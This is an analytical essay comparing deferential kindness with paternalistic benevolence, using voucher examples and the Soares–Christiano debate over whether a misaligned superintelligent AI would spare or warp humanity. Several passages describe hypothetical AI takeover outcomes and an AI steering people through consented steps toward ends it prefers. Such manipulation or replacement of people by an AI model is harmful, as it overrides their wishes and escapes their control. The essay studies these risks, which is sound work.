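# Is respecting other people's preferences a more complex disposition than benefiting them by one's own standards?

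## Two ways of being kind, and what "more complex" could mean

A person who wants to help others can have either of two aims. Deferential kindness is wanting others to get what they want, because they want it. Own-standard benevolence is wanting others to fare well by the benefactor's idea of what is good for them. Philosophers usually discuss this contrast under paternalism, and economists under altruism. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked which of the two is more complicated for a mind to have.

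A woman comes into some money and wants to spend it on a motorcycle. Her brother loves her and thinks motorcycles are a bad idea. If his kindness is deferential, he helps her compare models, drives her to the dealer and perhaps lends her the last few hundred dollars. He may mention the accident figures, since she would presumably want to know them, and then he drops the subject. If he is benevolent by his own standard, he steers her toward saving the money instead. He talks up the savings account and makes himself unavailable on the day of the test ride, and if he held the money in trust for her, he would never release it for the motorcycle. In either case he is sincere and gains nothing for himself.

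The question about complexity comes from a debate over what a very powerful AI would do with the humans around it. Suppose the AI cared mostly about other things but was kind enough to spend a tiny share of its resources on people. If its kindness were deferential, it might let humans go on living more or less as they chose, because they want to and this would take few of its resources. If its kindness were own-standard, it might spend the same tiny share on turning humans into something it considered better off, and they might find the result about as bad as being killed. The AI researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagree about which kind of kindness is more likely to arise.

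### The two dispositions as utility functions

Economists drew a similar line in models of the family. A utility function scores outcomes, giving higher scores to those a person prefers. In Gary Becker's 1981 model, as *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity* (1994) describes it, the parent's utility depends partly on the child's utility. Robert Pollak proposed in 1988 that the parent's utility also depends directly on the child's consumption of certain goods. Becker's parent is pleased by anything that makes the child more satisfied, while Pollak's parent also values particular goods, such as piano lessons, for their own sake. Economists call Becker's kind of concern non-paternalistic altruism, and Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, set out the conditions under which such utility functions exist.

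For the brother and sister, the pure forms look like this:

Deferential kindness: U = c + a·V(r, s)

Own-standard benevolence: U = c + a·W(r, s)

U is the brother's utility and c is what he gets from his own consumption. His sister receives amounts r and s of two goods. V is her ranking of such bundles, and W is his ranking of them on her behalf. The number a, which is above zero, measures how much he cares about her, so a trace of kindness means a small a. Because a appears in both lines, the strength of someone's kindness is separate from its type.

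Suppose the brother now has $1,200 to spend on her, in twelve $100 vouchers. Each voucher buys either one day on a rented motorcycle (r) or one deposit in a savings account that she cannot touch until she is sixty (s). She has no other money to move between the two and cannot trade the vouchers. She wants some of both but prefers riding, so let V = r²s. He prefers saving for her, so let W = rs². Because the size of the gift is fixed, c and a don't affect how he splits it.

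| Riding days, deposits | Her score (r²s) | His score for her (rs²) | Cash that would please her as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 | 256 | 128 | $1,200 |
| 6, 6 | 216 | 216 | $1,134 |
| 4, 8 | 128 | 256 | $952 |

The deferential brother chooses eight riding days and four deposits, while the own-standard brother chooses four riding days and eight deposits. The scores only rank the gifts, so "half as good" has no meaning on that scale. The last column gives cash values because those can be compared by amount. With b hundred dollars of her own, she would spend two thirds on riding and score 4b³/27. That equals the own-standard gift's score of 128 when b is about 9.52. Judged by her preferences, the own-standard gift therefore wastes roughly $250 of the $1,200.

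Pollak's parent falls between the two dispositions. Suppose the brother ranks gifts by r²s·sᵏ, where k is the extra weight he puts on her saving as such. (Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, her utility plus a term for savings.) At k = 0 he gives eight and four, at k = 1 six and six, and at k = 3 four and eight, which is the own-standard gift. So a real benefactor can be anywhere on a scale, and the "two dispositions" are two points on it.

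If the brother had given her cash, she would have bought the eight and four herself. Whether a benefactor gives money or goods is therefore a rough test of which disposition they have. Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) ran this test with real gifts in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* Their subjects could donate money or nicotine patches to a diabetic smoker who was willing to pay something for patches, but less than the market price. When subjects could give both, more than 90% of the donations were given as patches.

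A more general way to tell the dispositions apart is to change the beneficiary's preferences and see whether the gift changes. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, describe a benefactor by a rule that takes in the beneficiary's preferences and returns the preferences the benefactor acts on. Their "conformist" returns the beneficiary's preferences unchanged, while their paternalist returns the same ranking whoever the beneficiary is. If the sister developed a passion for saving, the conformist brother would switch to giving four and eight, which the paternalist brother was already giving, so nobody could tell them apart from the gift alone.

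This scheme leaves out selfishness. Dziewulski and Woźny use the same constant rule for the egocentric parent and the paternalistic one, since both act on a ranking that doesn't depend on the other person's wishes. The motorcycle case needs a finer distinction, because the brother who insists on savings does want his sister to do well. In the terms of *Varieties of Altruism* (2010), both brothers are psychological altruists, people who have other-directed desires or intentions rather than only appearing to from their behaviour.

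### Projection and paternalism

Suppose the sister opens the envelope and finds four riding days and eight deposits. She can tell that it is the wrong gift, but not why her brother chose it. Perhaps he loves saving and gave her what he would like himself, without noticing that she wanted something else, which is projection. Or perhaps he knew what she wanted and overrode it for her own good, which is paternalism.

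Telling the brother what the recipient wants will show whether he was projecting or being paternalistic. If he was projecting, he will be embarrassed and swap the vouchers, because he had the deferential utility function all along and had filled in V wrongly. If he was being paternalistic, he will reply that he already knew, and the information won't change his choice. So to identify a benefactor's goal, we have to look at cases where the benefactor already knows what the other person wants.

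People can mix these two ways of being kind. In the experiment behind *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), some participants could impose an option on another person. When they learned what that person preferred, they relied on that preference and their own to a similar extent. Some of what looks like projection evidently persists even when people know what the other person prefers. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, found a similar mixture among people who could restrict others' choices between payments at different dates. The interveners often removed impatient options, believing that this helped. They acted as if to bring the other person's choices into line with their own aspirations, rather than to remove temptations they wished they could resist themselves. The economists call this "ideals-projective" paternalism. "Projective" refers to where the standard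 comes from, and a benefactor can hold such a standard while knowing that the other person does not share it.

Philosophers often define "paternalism" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyzes it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the interference will supposedly do them good. The voucher gift may well not count as interference, since the sister had no claim on her brother's money. The entry raises the same doubt about a father who leaves a child's share of an inheritance to the child's sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. This hardly matters for comparing dispositions, because the motive is the same whether or not the benefactor has the power to interfere.

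The same entry's distinction between weak and strong paternalism does matter here. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that would defeat the person's own ends, for instance by forcing a seatbelt on someone who really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist also overrules the ends, for instance by forcing a helmet on a rider who prefers the wind in her hair to being safer. Only strong paternalism is a clear case of own-standard benevolence. If the sister is about to ride off on a machine without knowing that its brakes have failed, a brother who grabs the handlebars is serving what she wants. A deferential benefactor must therefore choose between what she asks for now and her extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. The more the benefactor relies on extrapolated volition, the more room there is for the benefactor's own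 ideas to influence the decision.

Wanting someone to have what she wants also differs from wanting what is in her interest. Schmidtz remarks in *Reasons for Altruism* that many people have preferences whose satisfaction would not serve their interests. How much preferences and interests differ depends on one's theory of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism describes a mother who withholds advice from her adult son out of respect for him, though she fears he will decide badly. She accepts what she expects to be a worse outcome for him. Someone who benefited him purely by her own standards would have no reason to do this, unless those standards already gave weight to his running his own life.

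In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith builds his account of niceness around this kind of respect. He says niceness involves "direct responsiveness to the preferences of the agents you're interacting with", and contrasts it with "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do within the space that is properly theirs. One of his examples is Jim, who watches trashy television in a drunken haze and would get more pleasure out of Mozart. A benefactor with meddling preferences has a reason to interfere. Carlsmith does not think that others' preferences should settle everything, because a benefactor who simply did what other people want would run into problems with sadists, among others. The deferential kindness he defends therefore gives other people's preferences only some weight of their own.

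### Four meanings of "more complex"

The claim that deferential kindness is the more complex disposition could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

"More complex" could mean that the goal takes longer to write down. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest exact statement of a goal, given a language and what is already known. The conformist rule looks very short by this measure because it is a pointer, a goal that refers to the values in someone else's mind instead of listing them. The paternalist rule has to contain a whole ranking of the things that might happen to a person. But the pointer is short only for a benefactor who already has some grasp of what the other person's values are. A usable version also needs room for exceptions. It has to deal with the sadist and specify which matters are the sister's own business (the motorcycle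 is, the noise at two in the morning perhaps not). Dziewulski and Woźny point out that when a benefactor combines another person's utility with other concerns, two utility formulas that rank that person's options identically can lead to different choices. A benefactor who defers only in part therefore needs a scale for that person's utility as well as a pointer to their values.

Or they could mean that the goal takes more thinking to act on. "Win at chess" is a short goal that takes an enormous amount of thought, while a railway timetable is long and takes almost none to follow. The deferential brother has to ask, watch and guess, and he has to guess a great deal if he is aiming at what his sister would want on reflection. A brother who thinks everybody should save can act without having met her, but one whose standard was "whatever leaves her healthiest at seventy" would have plenty of thinking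 to do.

In a third sense, a disposition is more complex if a process such as evolution or AI training arrives at it less easily. This depends on target size, the share of the dispositions the process could produce that count as hitting the target. Target size can differ sharply from description length. An exact account of how a bird cares for its young would take many pages, yet evolution has produced parental care many times. The rule "Always take the seventh option" fits on one line, but it is hard to think of an environment in which it would evolve. Target size also depends on what counts as a hit. The target is much larger if it includes any disposition that leaves humans alive and mostly free to run their own lives than if it includes only perfect deference.

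Finally, there is fragility, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes when the disposition is slightly wrong. In the voucher example, this depends on the kind of error. A brother who misjudges his sister by one voucher and gives seven riding days and five deposits costs her about $17 by her own reckoning. If his picture of her good leaves out riding altogether, he gives twelve deposits, her score is zero, and the whole $1,200 is worth nothing to her. Short goals can be fragile too. Alongside the conformist, Dziewulski and Woźny define a "contrarian", who prefers one thing to another exactly when the beneficiary prefers the reverse. The two rules are almost equally short and differ by one reversal, but a contrarian brother would also give her something worth nothing to her.

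Writers in this debate often infer target size from description length, reasoning that a mind is likely to end up with deferential kindness if it is simple to state. This assumes that evolution and training produce goals with short descriptions more readily than goals with long ones. That may be true on average and still fail for a particular short goal if nothing in the mind's history rewarded it.

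## The case that respecting preferences is the harder target

Respecting someone's preferences seems to be the harder target because it requires three things at once. The benefactor must have a roughly correct picture of what the person wants, treat the person's wanting something as itself a reason to provide it, and hold back any private judgment of what would be good for them. A benefactor who fails at any one of these has a different disposition.

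If the brother with the vouchers misunderstands his sister, he is projecting. He may instead understand her but give her wishes no authority. He may still ask about them, but only as evidence about what is good for her, and he ignores them when they conflict with her good. Or he may not care about her at all and use what he knows to sell her something. A commenter on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) made the same point about AI, that a system can understand a value without holding it. Finally, he may know what his sister wants and care about it, yet be unable to keep his own opinion out of the decision. Then he is a paternalist and gives her extra savings deposits.

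Most of the list also applies to own-standard benevolence, even though it seems to need only a standard and the wish to see the other person meet it. The brother who wants his sister to save has to know that she would spend cash on riding; otherwise he would just give her cash. Shopkeepers, negotiators and thieves also need to know what other people want, so a mind that deals with others will probably learn to model their values, whatever it then does with the knowledge. The requirement of authority has a counterpart too, since the brother has to care how his sister fares.

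The third part, restraint, may add no complexity. The formula for deferential kindness, U = c + a·V, does not contain W. A benefactor needs restraint only if it has opinions about how other people should live, and the more of them it has, the more it must exclude. The three-part argument is therefore only as good as the reasons for expecting a benefactor to have opinions about the beneficiary's life.

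### What counts as getting what you want

Soares gave his reasons in a 2023 exchange with Christiano, which *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints. Christiano had suggested that an AI might care a tiny bit about existing weak agents getting what they want, as he thinks humans do. Soares called this pseudokindness, because he thought "kindness" carried too much baggage. He wrote that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would care in that way.

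One reason was that pseudokindness is underdefined. If an AI satisfied people's preferences by granting their wishes, only the most careful people would come out alive and well. It could also follow what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or their extrapolated volition, and these could lead to very different futures. Soares also asked whether a pseudokind AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let it grow up. The baby presumably has no view on this, though the adult it would become does.

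Asking for consent at each step would not remove the difficulty. Soares imagined creatures whose preferences are not very consistent and who agree to every change along the way, but end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had worked out their extrapolated volition at the start. He compared them to teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. A reader of the reprint added that there is no single correct way to decide which part of a human is the agent with the preferences. An AI might settle on people's momentary states of mind and fill the universe with copies frozen in bliss.

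Soares could see "grant all their wishes (within a budget)" being a simple or natural thing for a mind to care about, but he was much more skeptical about "do right by them in an intuitively-reasonable way". Conceding that some deference may be simple strengthens his position, because the kind a mind might easily arrive at is dangerous to the people it serves, and it takes a good deal of philosophy to specify the kind they would want.

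In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and fellow AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want". It is one preference among millions or billions, but enough for the AI to give people a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources. They then describe seven ways the AI might interpret this preference. These are illustrations, and they expect the real outcome to be much weirder, if an AI acquires such a preference at all. The last column of the table adds the question that an AI with its own standard of human welfare would face at the same point.

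| What the AI does | What goes wrong | The question for an AI with its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grants anyone any wish, within a small budget of energy and matter | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | May one person's good cost everyone else theirs? |
| Keeps people apart and grants each of them limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | How much of a good thing is safe to give at once? |
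| Builds a small world and satisfies every apparent preference, including spite | Pain and cruelty fill the world | Is enjoying cruelty good for the person who enjoys it? |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | The values chafe as people grow wiser over tens of thousands of years | May the standard change? |
| Lets people change but steers how they do it | People turn into whatever suits the AI | What should people grow into? |
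| Counts almost every life form equally as a person | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise | Whose welfare counts? |
| Copies people's brains into a simulation and leaves them alone there | Whoever masters the simulation first rules it for good | Does a copy's welfare count, and who protects the copies from each other? |

An AI with its own standard has at least as much to settle as a deferential one. It has to decide who counts as a person, whether copies count and whether its standard may change. It also has to choose the standard by deciding how much pleasure, health, achievement and everything else contribute to a good life. A deferential AI can take much of that from the people it is helping. So the number of open choices does not by itself make deference more complex.

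An AI that benefits people by its own standard has own-standard benevolence, whatever that standard is. This includes an AI that sincerely thinks nematodes have the best lives and turns people into something like nematodes for their own good. But an AI that tries to give people what they want can fill in the details of that goal in a way that fails to respect their preferences. Own-standard benevolence is therefore the larger target, though largely because its definition accepts any standard.

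If the target is instead a life that people would accept, most own-standard benefactors miss it too. And if acting on any reading of "what they want" counts as deference, most of the AIs in the table are deferential. The one that steers people's growth is not, because its own preferences have replaced theirs. Much of the case that deference is the narrower target depends on judging deference by its results and own-standard benevolence by its intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need this comparison, since they expect a good outcome to require an AI that cares about people in just the right way.

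Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, saw a further problem in the word "existing". He asked why a benefactor should favor minds that happen to exist over those that could exist and might be better to be kind to. He thought it more likely than not that he would end up giving no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022. An AI that thought about kindness for long enough might come to direct it at an idealized human instead of real ones. Habryka expected that so much reflection would change the idea of kindness in one of thousands or millions of possible ways, few of which would suit present-day people.

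Christiano doubted that humans would drop 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. A commenter argued that an AI with anything like kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it could foresee finding horrifying. Habryka answered that the result would horrify us, but the AI would feel fine about it. That seems right, since people who talk themselves into a strange moral view seldom feel that anything has gone wrong. But the danger of replacement is at least as great when a benefactor acts by its own standards. If it has an ideal of human life, it has an obvious reason to replace people who fall short of it. Deference gives some protection, because most people don't want to be replaced.

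### When something better lies close by

Soares also argued that a benefactor may abandon a goal that would take only a millionth of its resources if that goal is "right near something even better". For example, he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish. But if the same $5 could satisfy their preferences in a way that eventually led them to ascend to something higher and learn the meaning of friendship, he would buy that instead, because it is connected to the rest of what he values.

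The vouchers show how this can happen. A purely deferential brother who cares only a little about his sister gives her a small gift, but still the one she wants. Now suppose he also cares about her good as he sees it. His spending on himself reduces the size of the gift, but his ideas about her good change what is in it. Say he judges gifts by the logarithms of her score, r²s, and his, rs², and gives his nine times the weight. He then gives her 4.4 riding days and 7.6 deposits, if fractions are allowed. With no concern for her wishes he would have given four and eight, so that concern adds less than half a riding day. With ten times the money he would buy ten times as much of each, so great wealth can turn a slight concern for someone into a large gift without bringing the mix any closer to what she wants.

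This matters to anyone who hopes that an AI with vast resources will treat people well even if it cares about them only a little. The hope is reasonable if the AI's other interests don't concern people. An AI that cared mostly about calculating digits of pi would want computers and energy, and might leave a small share of them for whatever people wanted. But if it also had strong ideas about what people should be like, it would use even that small share according to those ideas.

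Christiano had set part of this problem aside at the start by limiting his claim to AIs that care too little about people to spare them. He excluded AIs with spite or other strong preferences incompatible with human survival. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trace of respect for weak agents wouldn't also have a trace of pleasure in exercising power over them. Christiano replied that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and that he objected only to the confident prediction that it would not care at all. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. By the end, Christiano and Soares were closer on whether an AI might care about people at all than on whether people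 would benefit from it.

### One preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares generalize this in the book's supplement, arguing that an AI's other preferences will distort any single small one. They compare it to the human wish to preserve nature. If people had the technology, they would probably not preserve nature as it is. They might alter the mosquitoes that kill children, and if they kept the parasitic larvae that eat living flesh, they might alter them to release an anesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

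Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that having only some human values is different from having all of them weakly. A superintelligence that had all human values at low weight might eventually give people something they would like, but one that had most human values and no taste for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this particular outcome, since engineers who could get that close would presumably get the rest right too. They also don't think anyone would have to list every human desire, because an AI might in principle aim at human preferences indirectly.

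The comparison with nature supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. Nature has no preferences, and a person who alters the larvae is partly serving the animal the larvae are eating, which clearly doesn't want to be eaten. In that case, something close to deference to the animal overrides the wish to preserve nature. A better test of whether people's other values distort their deference is how they treat a creature that has preferences.

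A commenter on Soares's post offered such a case. He loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of his own resources to end it. He liked chickens and wished them well, but he "would not bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens in it. This is compatible with respecting the preferences of every living chicken, since chickens presumably have no view about the distant future of their species. People do have views about the future of humanity, so an AI that felt about humans as he felt about chickens might treat everyone alive kindly and still let humanity die out, against most people's wishes. To defer to those wishes, it would have to care about their descendants as well.

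Most people do much less for chickens than he would. Another reader accepted that humanity may spend more than a millionth of its resources on animals' preferences, but pointed out that it spends far more on meat, cheese and eggs. A little respect for a hen's preferences does her little good if people want eggs more. Competing wants can outweigh respect without distorting what it means, and they can outweigh an own-standard benefactor's concern for hens just as easily.

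How much distortion harms the beneficiary depends on what else the benefactor values. If the brother weighs the two rankings equally, the six-and-six gift leaves his sister only about $66 worse off, because they value the same two things. If he had wanted her to own $1,200 worth of buttons, equal weighting would have left her much worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's values to be strange in this way. They think we overlook bad interpretations of a wish because we usually deal with other humans, who share many of our values without our noticing.

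*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by Joe Carlsmith, questions how alien AI values would be. Developers begin by training current systems on a vast amount of human material, he points out, and this may make them human-like in many ways. If he is right, the distortion could be closer to the savings account than to the buttons. That would also help the beneficiaries of an own-standard AI, and might help them more, since nothing else in its makeup would lead it toward what they want.

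### The young aliens

Soares's remaining argument concerns Christiano's main evidence, that humans already care a little about what weaker creatures want. If one kind of mind turned out that way, others might too. Soares doubted that humans had. He guessed that if we met fledgling aliens, we would teach them the meaning of friendship rather than fulfill their desires or leave them alone to mature. He considered the reply that, if it took few enough resources, we might make two copies of the alien civilization, teach one and grant the wishes of the other, but he was skeptical that we would bother. He concluded that humans may be kind but are not pseudokind, because their kindness includes a desire to influence how others develop.

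Nobody has met any aliens, so this is one person's guess about what people would do. But the guess is plausible, and it fits the mixture of motives in the experiment behind *Knowledge and Freedom*. That mixture counts against the idea that pure deference is common, but it is what one would expect if minds sometimes end up with some deference. Soares needs the further claim that the other motives usually decide the outcome, and his story doesn't test that claim because the aliens in it don't object to the lessons.

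Christiano thought most people would consult the creatures they were helping and try something else if the creatures hated the plan. The youth of Soares's aliens also matters, because adults teach children many things the children never asked to learn, but most of those adults would not try to improve a neighbor uninvited. It is much less obvious that we would insist on friendship if the aliens were an old civilization that had heard about it and declined.

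People might still be less restrained if nobody could make them hold back. One reader of the exchange argued that people learned to care for others in ways the others would endorse because, over thousands of years, the victims of clumsy caring pushed back. On this view, a Stone Age or medieval person with superintelligent power would probably have made their loved ones miserable. If so, restraint develops in response to beneficiaries strong enough to object, and a benefactor that never faced any might not develop it. This is a better argument for a small target than the young aliens are, because it identifies something that may have to happen before deference appears. But the reader supported it with a general account of cultural history and gave no specific cases.

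Soares also thought that well-meaning humans would have a hard time giving aliens power and wisdom in the right ways, at least without working out their extrapolated volition. A commenter on the original post asked, "Isn't the worst case scenario just leaving the aliens alone?" Humans who feared ruining the aliens could decline to give them either. The commenter added that a person who cares about what aliens want can also care about how the aliens would want to change their minds.

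Holding back when unsure is a good answer to the worry about granting foolish wishes. The brother doesn't need a complete theory of his sister's good to leave her savings alone, and a benefactor that holds back when unsure can manage with a rough idea of what the beneficiary wants. This works less well where leaving someone alone is harmful. A baby left alone dies, and the simulated people in the supplement end up under a permanent dictator because the AI leaves them alone. The benefactor may also have to give up a lot if it has other plans for the planet the beneficiaries live on.

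In Soares's story, humans could also leave the aliens alone, but he thought they wouldn't, because they would like the alternative better. Doubt helps only if it is about what the aliens would accept. A brother who is certain that saving is good for his sister, and never wonders whether she would mind, has no reason to leave her alone.

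## The case that respecting preferences is simple and common

Most people who want to help someone wonder whether that person would mind, and Christiano bases his argument on this habit. He thinks humans clearly have a small amount of deferential kindness, even without a theory of what others would want on reflection.

In the exchange that *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints, Christiano uses cows as an example. He argues that people care a little about what the actual cows want, since anyone who merely liked having cows around could replace them with better cow-shaped objects. People try to work out what cows want and to avoid doing anything the cows would find "crazy and perverse" if they understood it. People do kill cows, but only because they get something out of it. Factory farming still makes cows an awkward example. Christiano thought humanity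 would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, with cows getting a small part of that.

He measured kindness by the share of a mind's resources that it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want, and he deliberately chose a share as small as a millionth. He was interested in minds that would take trivial trouble over a weaker species but make no big sacrifice for it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he objected to the confidence of people who put it near 100%.

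### Asking the beneficiary

Christiano read Soares as implying that the fish in Soares's example would object to the future that humans had arranged for them, if they could see it, as strongly as we object to murder. Christiano thought ordinary people would find this out and stop. If the creatures really dislike the proposed help, he wrote, "we should try a different tactic for helping them".

A benefactor who follows this rule needs feedback more than knowledge. Suppose the brother doesn't know how his sister ranks the alternatives and starts from the gift he would choose himself, four riding days and eight deposits. He repeatedly offers to swap one deposit for one riding day. She accepts four swaps and refuses the fifth, because nine riding days and three deposits would score 243 on her ranking, while eight riding days and four deposits score 256. After five questions he has arrived at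 the gift that a perfectly informed deferential brother would have chosen, without learning her formula.

Christiano sets a lower standard than this. His test is whether the beneficiary ends up with something it considers as bad as death, and the sister doesn't consider a savings account that bad. Soares had argued that only precisely the right form of caring would be enough. Christiano called this "a really misleading sense of how values work and what targets are narrow".

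Asking about preferences has limits. A cow can't answer, and a person can't answer in time if the first attempt at help kills her. The benefactor also has to ask everyone the plan affects. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 supplement that grants one person's wish for humanity's destruction hasn't done this. And a yes is weak evidence of what someone wants if the benefactor is persuasive enough to get them to agree to anything.

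Christiano allowed that some utilitarians might be an exception among humans and, without reflection, help people in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder. He attributed this partly to their impartiality between creatures that exist and creatures that could exist instead. Habryka, who expected reflection to wear away his own special concern for existing creatures, didn't think impartiality was the cause. He suspected that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" were all confused concepts that made the goal sound simpler than it was. He compared them to the idea of gods. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky, but later people do nothing because they no longer think the word "gods" refers to anything they could be kind to, not because they have become harsh.

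The comparison is limited, because people who don't want to die can say so, whatever happens to the concept of a preference. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher in the discussion, found it quite plausible that on reflection he would choose to stop existing so that the resources could go to something better, and he was willing to accept that choice in advance. But he expected that he would still want to keep alive any humans who preferred to exist.

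### One kind species

Christiano estimated that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth of their resources to this sort of concern. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found it striking that anyone could be so sure the next kind of mind would care a million times less.

A single observation can be strong evidence against a claim of extreme rarity. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one mind-making process in a trillion produces any kindness, and gives the remaining 1% to the view that one in ten does. They look at the first mind available, and it is kind. That result is a hundred billion times more likely if the second view is true, so their odds go from 99 to 1 in favor of extreme rarity to about a billion to one against it.

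This argument works only if nobody chose the trait because humans have it. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Every species has unusual traits, and any of them could single out its own afterwards as if they were significant. Christiano agreed that this problem would undermine the argument that our AI will probably like art because humans do. But he thought any evolved species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether it would kill them or be kind to them. The question therefore arises whether or not the species is kind, and humans turn out to be an example of kindness.

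Soares suspected that the criterion partly reflected human behavior, since doing right by people in an intuitively reasonable way might just describe how humans happen to do it. The suspicion is fair, but it has an answer. The aliens would ask whether their AI will treat them in a way they can live with, and that test isn't defined by what humans do. Humans pass it only if creatures weaker than us can live with how we treat them, and the evidence on that is much less tidy than Christiano's single observation.

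Evolution and AI training may also differ in how often they produce kindness. Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of contingencies in evolution. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky might give evolved aliens a 5% chance of being nice and AIs made by current methods about zero. Christiano replied that developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are kind, in settings where people strongly expect the AIs to appear kind. He accepted that the differences between evolution and training might lower the chance of kind AIs to 50% or somewhat less, but not to zero.

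Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly dumb, and if it had kept optimizing us as we got smart, we might have become less kind. Developers, by contrast, do keep optimizing an AI as it gets smart. He thought this would remove kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage in training. One reader came to think that kind aliens were somewhat likelier than 5%, but kept a low estimate for kind AI because of roughly the same opposing argument.

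Christiano also thought that messy minds were more likely to contain some kindness. If a mind has a million separate preferences, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 99.995% if the preferences arise independently. If either all of them are kind or none are, the chance remains one in 100,000. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

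Competition might later remove the trace of kindness. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expected competition for resources over many generations of AIs to erode "minute slivers of caring". Christiano considered the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness trivial, and his view fits the arithmetic if kindness takes a fixed share of resources. An AI lineage that gave away a millionth of its resources at every doubling would need about 693,000 doublings to fall to half the size of a rival that gave away nothing. Growing from a single atom to all the atoms in the observable universe takes fewer than 270 doublings. But the share may not be fixed. Another commenter pointed out that it would be highest at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. At that point people want to keep Earth, and there is not yet much else to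 compete over.

Some readers doubted that human kindness is as common as Christiano supposed. One noted that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, that millions of ordinary people followed each, and thought that an AI trained to emulate human minds could end up anywhere in that range. The inference therefore has a gap, because Christiano's millionth is a total for all of humanity, and an AI might resemble only some of us.

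### Agreeing to every step

Soares replied to the test of asking that he had in mind his creatures who agree to every change along the way, not beneficiaries who hate the help. Suppose the brother suggests a smaller motorcycle, and his sister agrees. After a year she agrees to ride only in summer, then to share the motorcycle with a neighbor, then to sell her half and bank the money. She is content throughout, but ends up with a savings account she would have laughed at in the beginning. Asking her at each step would reveal no objection. Asking her at the start about the final outcome would reveal one, but it would also let her younger self veto whatever her older self might come to want.

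Christiano answered that they were discussing humans, not every mind that someone could build, and that he wasn't talking about extrapolated volition in general. He asked what humans would do to a weaker species that could communicate clearly, had preferences about as coherent as ours and wasn't in our way. He imagined its members talking before the humans arrive. One thinks the humans seem to care a tiny bit about being nice and may let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about what the species' society should look like and will transform it in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano sided with the first. He said that in practice people who try to respect someone's preferences often rely on ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that they don't need extrapolated volition to avoid killing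 everyone.

Soares and Christiano held benefactors to different standards. Soares wanted the help to go well for the aliens by their own values, as extrapolated at the beginning. Christiano wanted it not to end in something the aliens would consider as bad as death, a standard that many more benefactors can meet. One commenter thought the wish not to die out as a species was so simple and deeply ingrained that almost any way of judging our desires would detect it. That seems right for most people, whose stated wishes, choices and extrapolated volition may differ on many things but usually agree on whether humanity should survive.

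The danger of the steps depends largely on who proposes them. People who change by living their own lives may end up with values that would have dismayed their ancestors, and few of the descendants mind. Consent protects people much less when the benefactor picks the steps and cares where they lead. With ten possible offers at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ routes, and a clever benefactor can search for one that leads where it wants and that the beneficiary will accept at every step. A purely deferential benefactor has no reason to search, though it could still do harm through carelessness, as with Soares's teenagers.

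Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested starting from strict nonintervention, in which the benefactor gives the weaker creatures and their surroundings some resources and leaves them undisturbed. He thought framing the problem in terms of preferences was a mistake, because it leads people to discuss ways of intervening instead of looking for acceptable options that avoid manipulation. The goal of nonintervention is short to state, but it gets longer once the benefactor has any contact with the creatures, because someone must then specify which influences are appropriate.

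### What the other person would mean by it

In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the commenter who suggested leaving the aliens alone also defined doing right by a person as "what that person would mean by 'doing right by me'". The definition is recursive because it contains the phrase it defines. The commenter thought it was either as simple as it looked or sensitive to strange details that might not be worth caring about.

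The recursion usually stops after one step. The brother asks what his sister means by doing right by her and finds something definite, such as help with the motorcycle and a warning if the brakes fail. If she means "whatever my doctor advises", he also has to find out what the doctor advises. The recursion never stops if the brother and sister each mean only "whatever the other means", because neither supplies anything definite.

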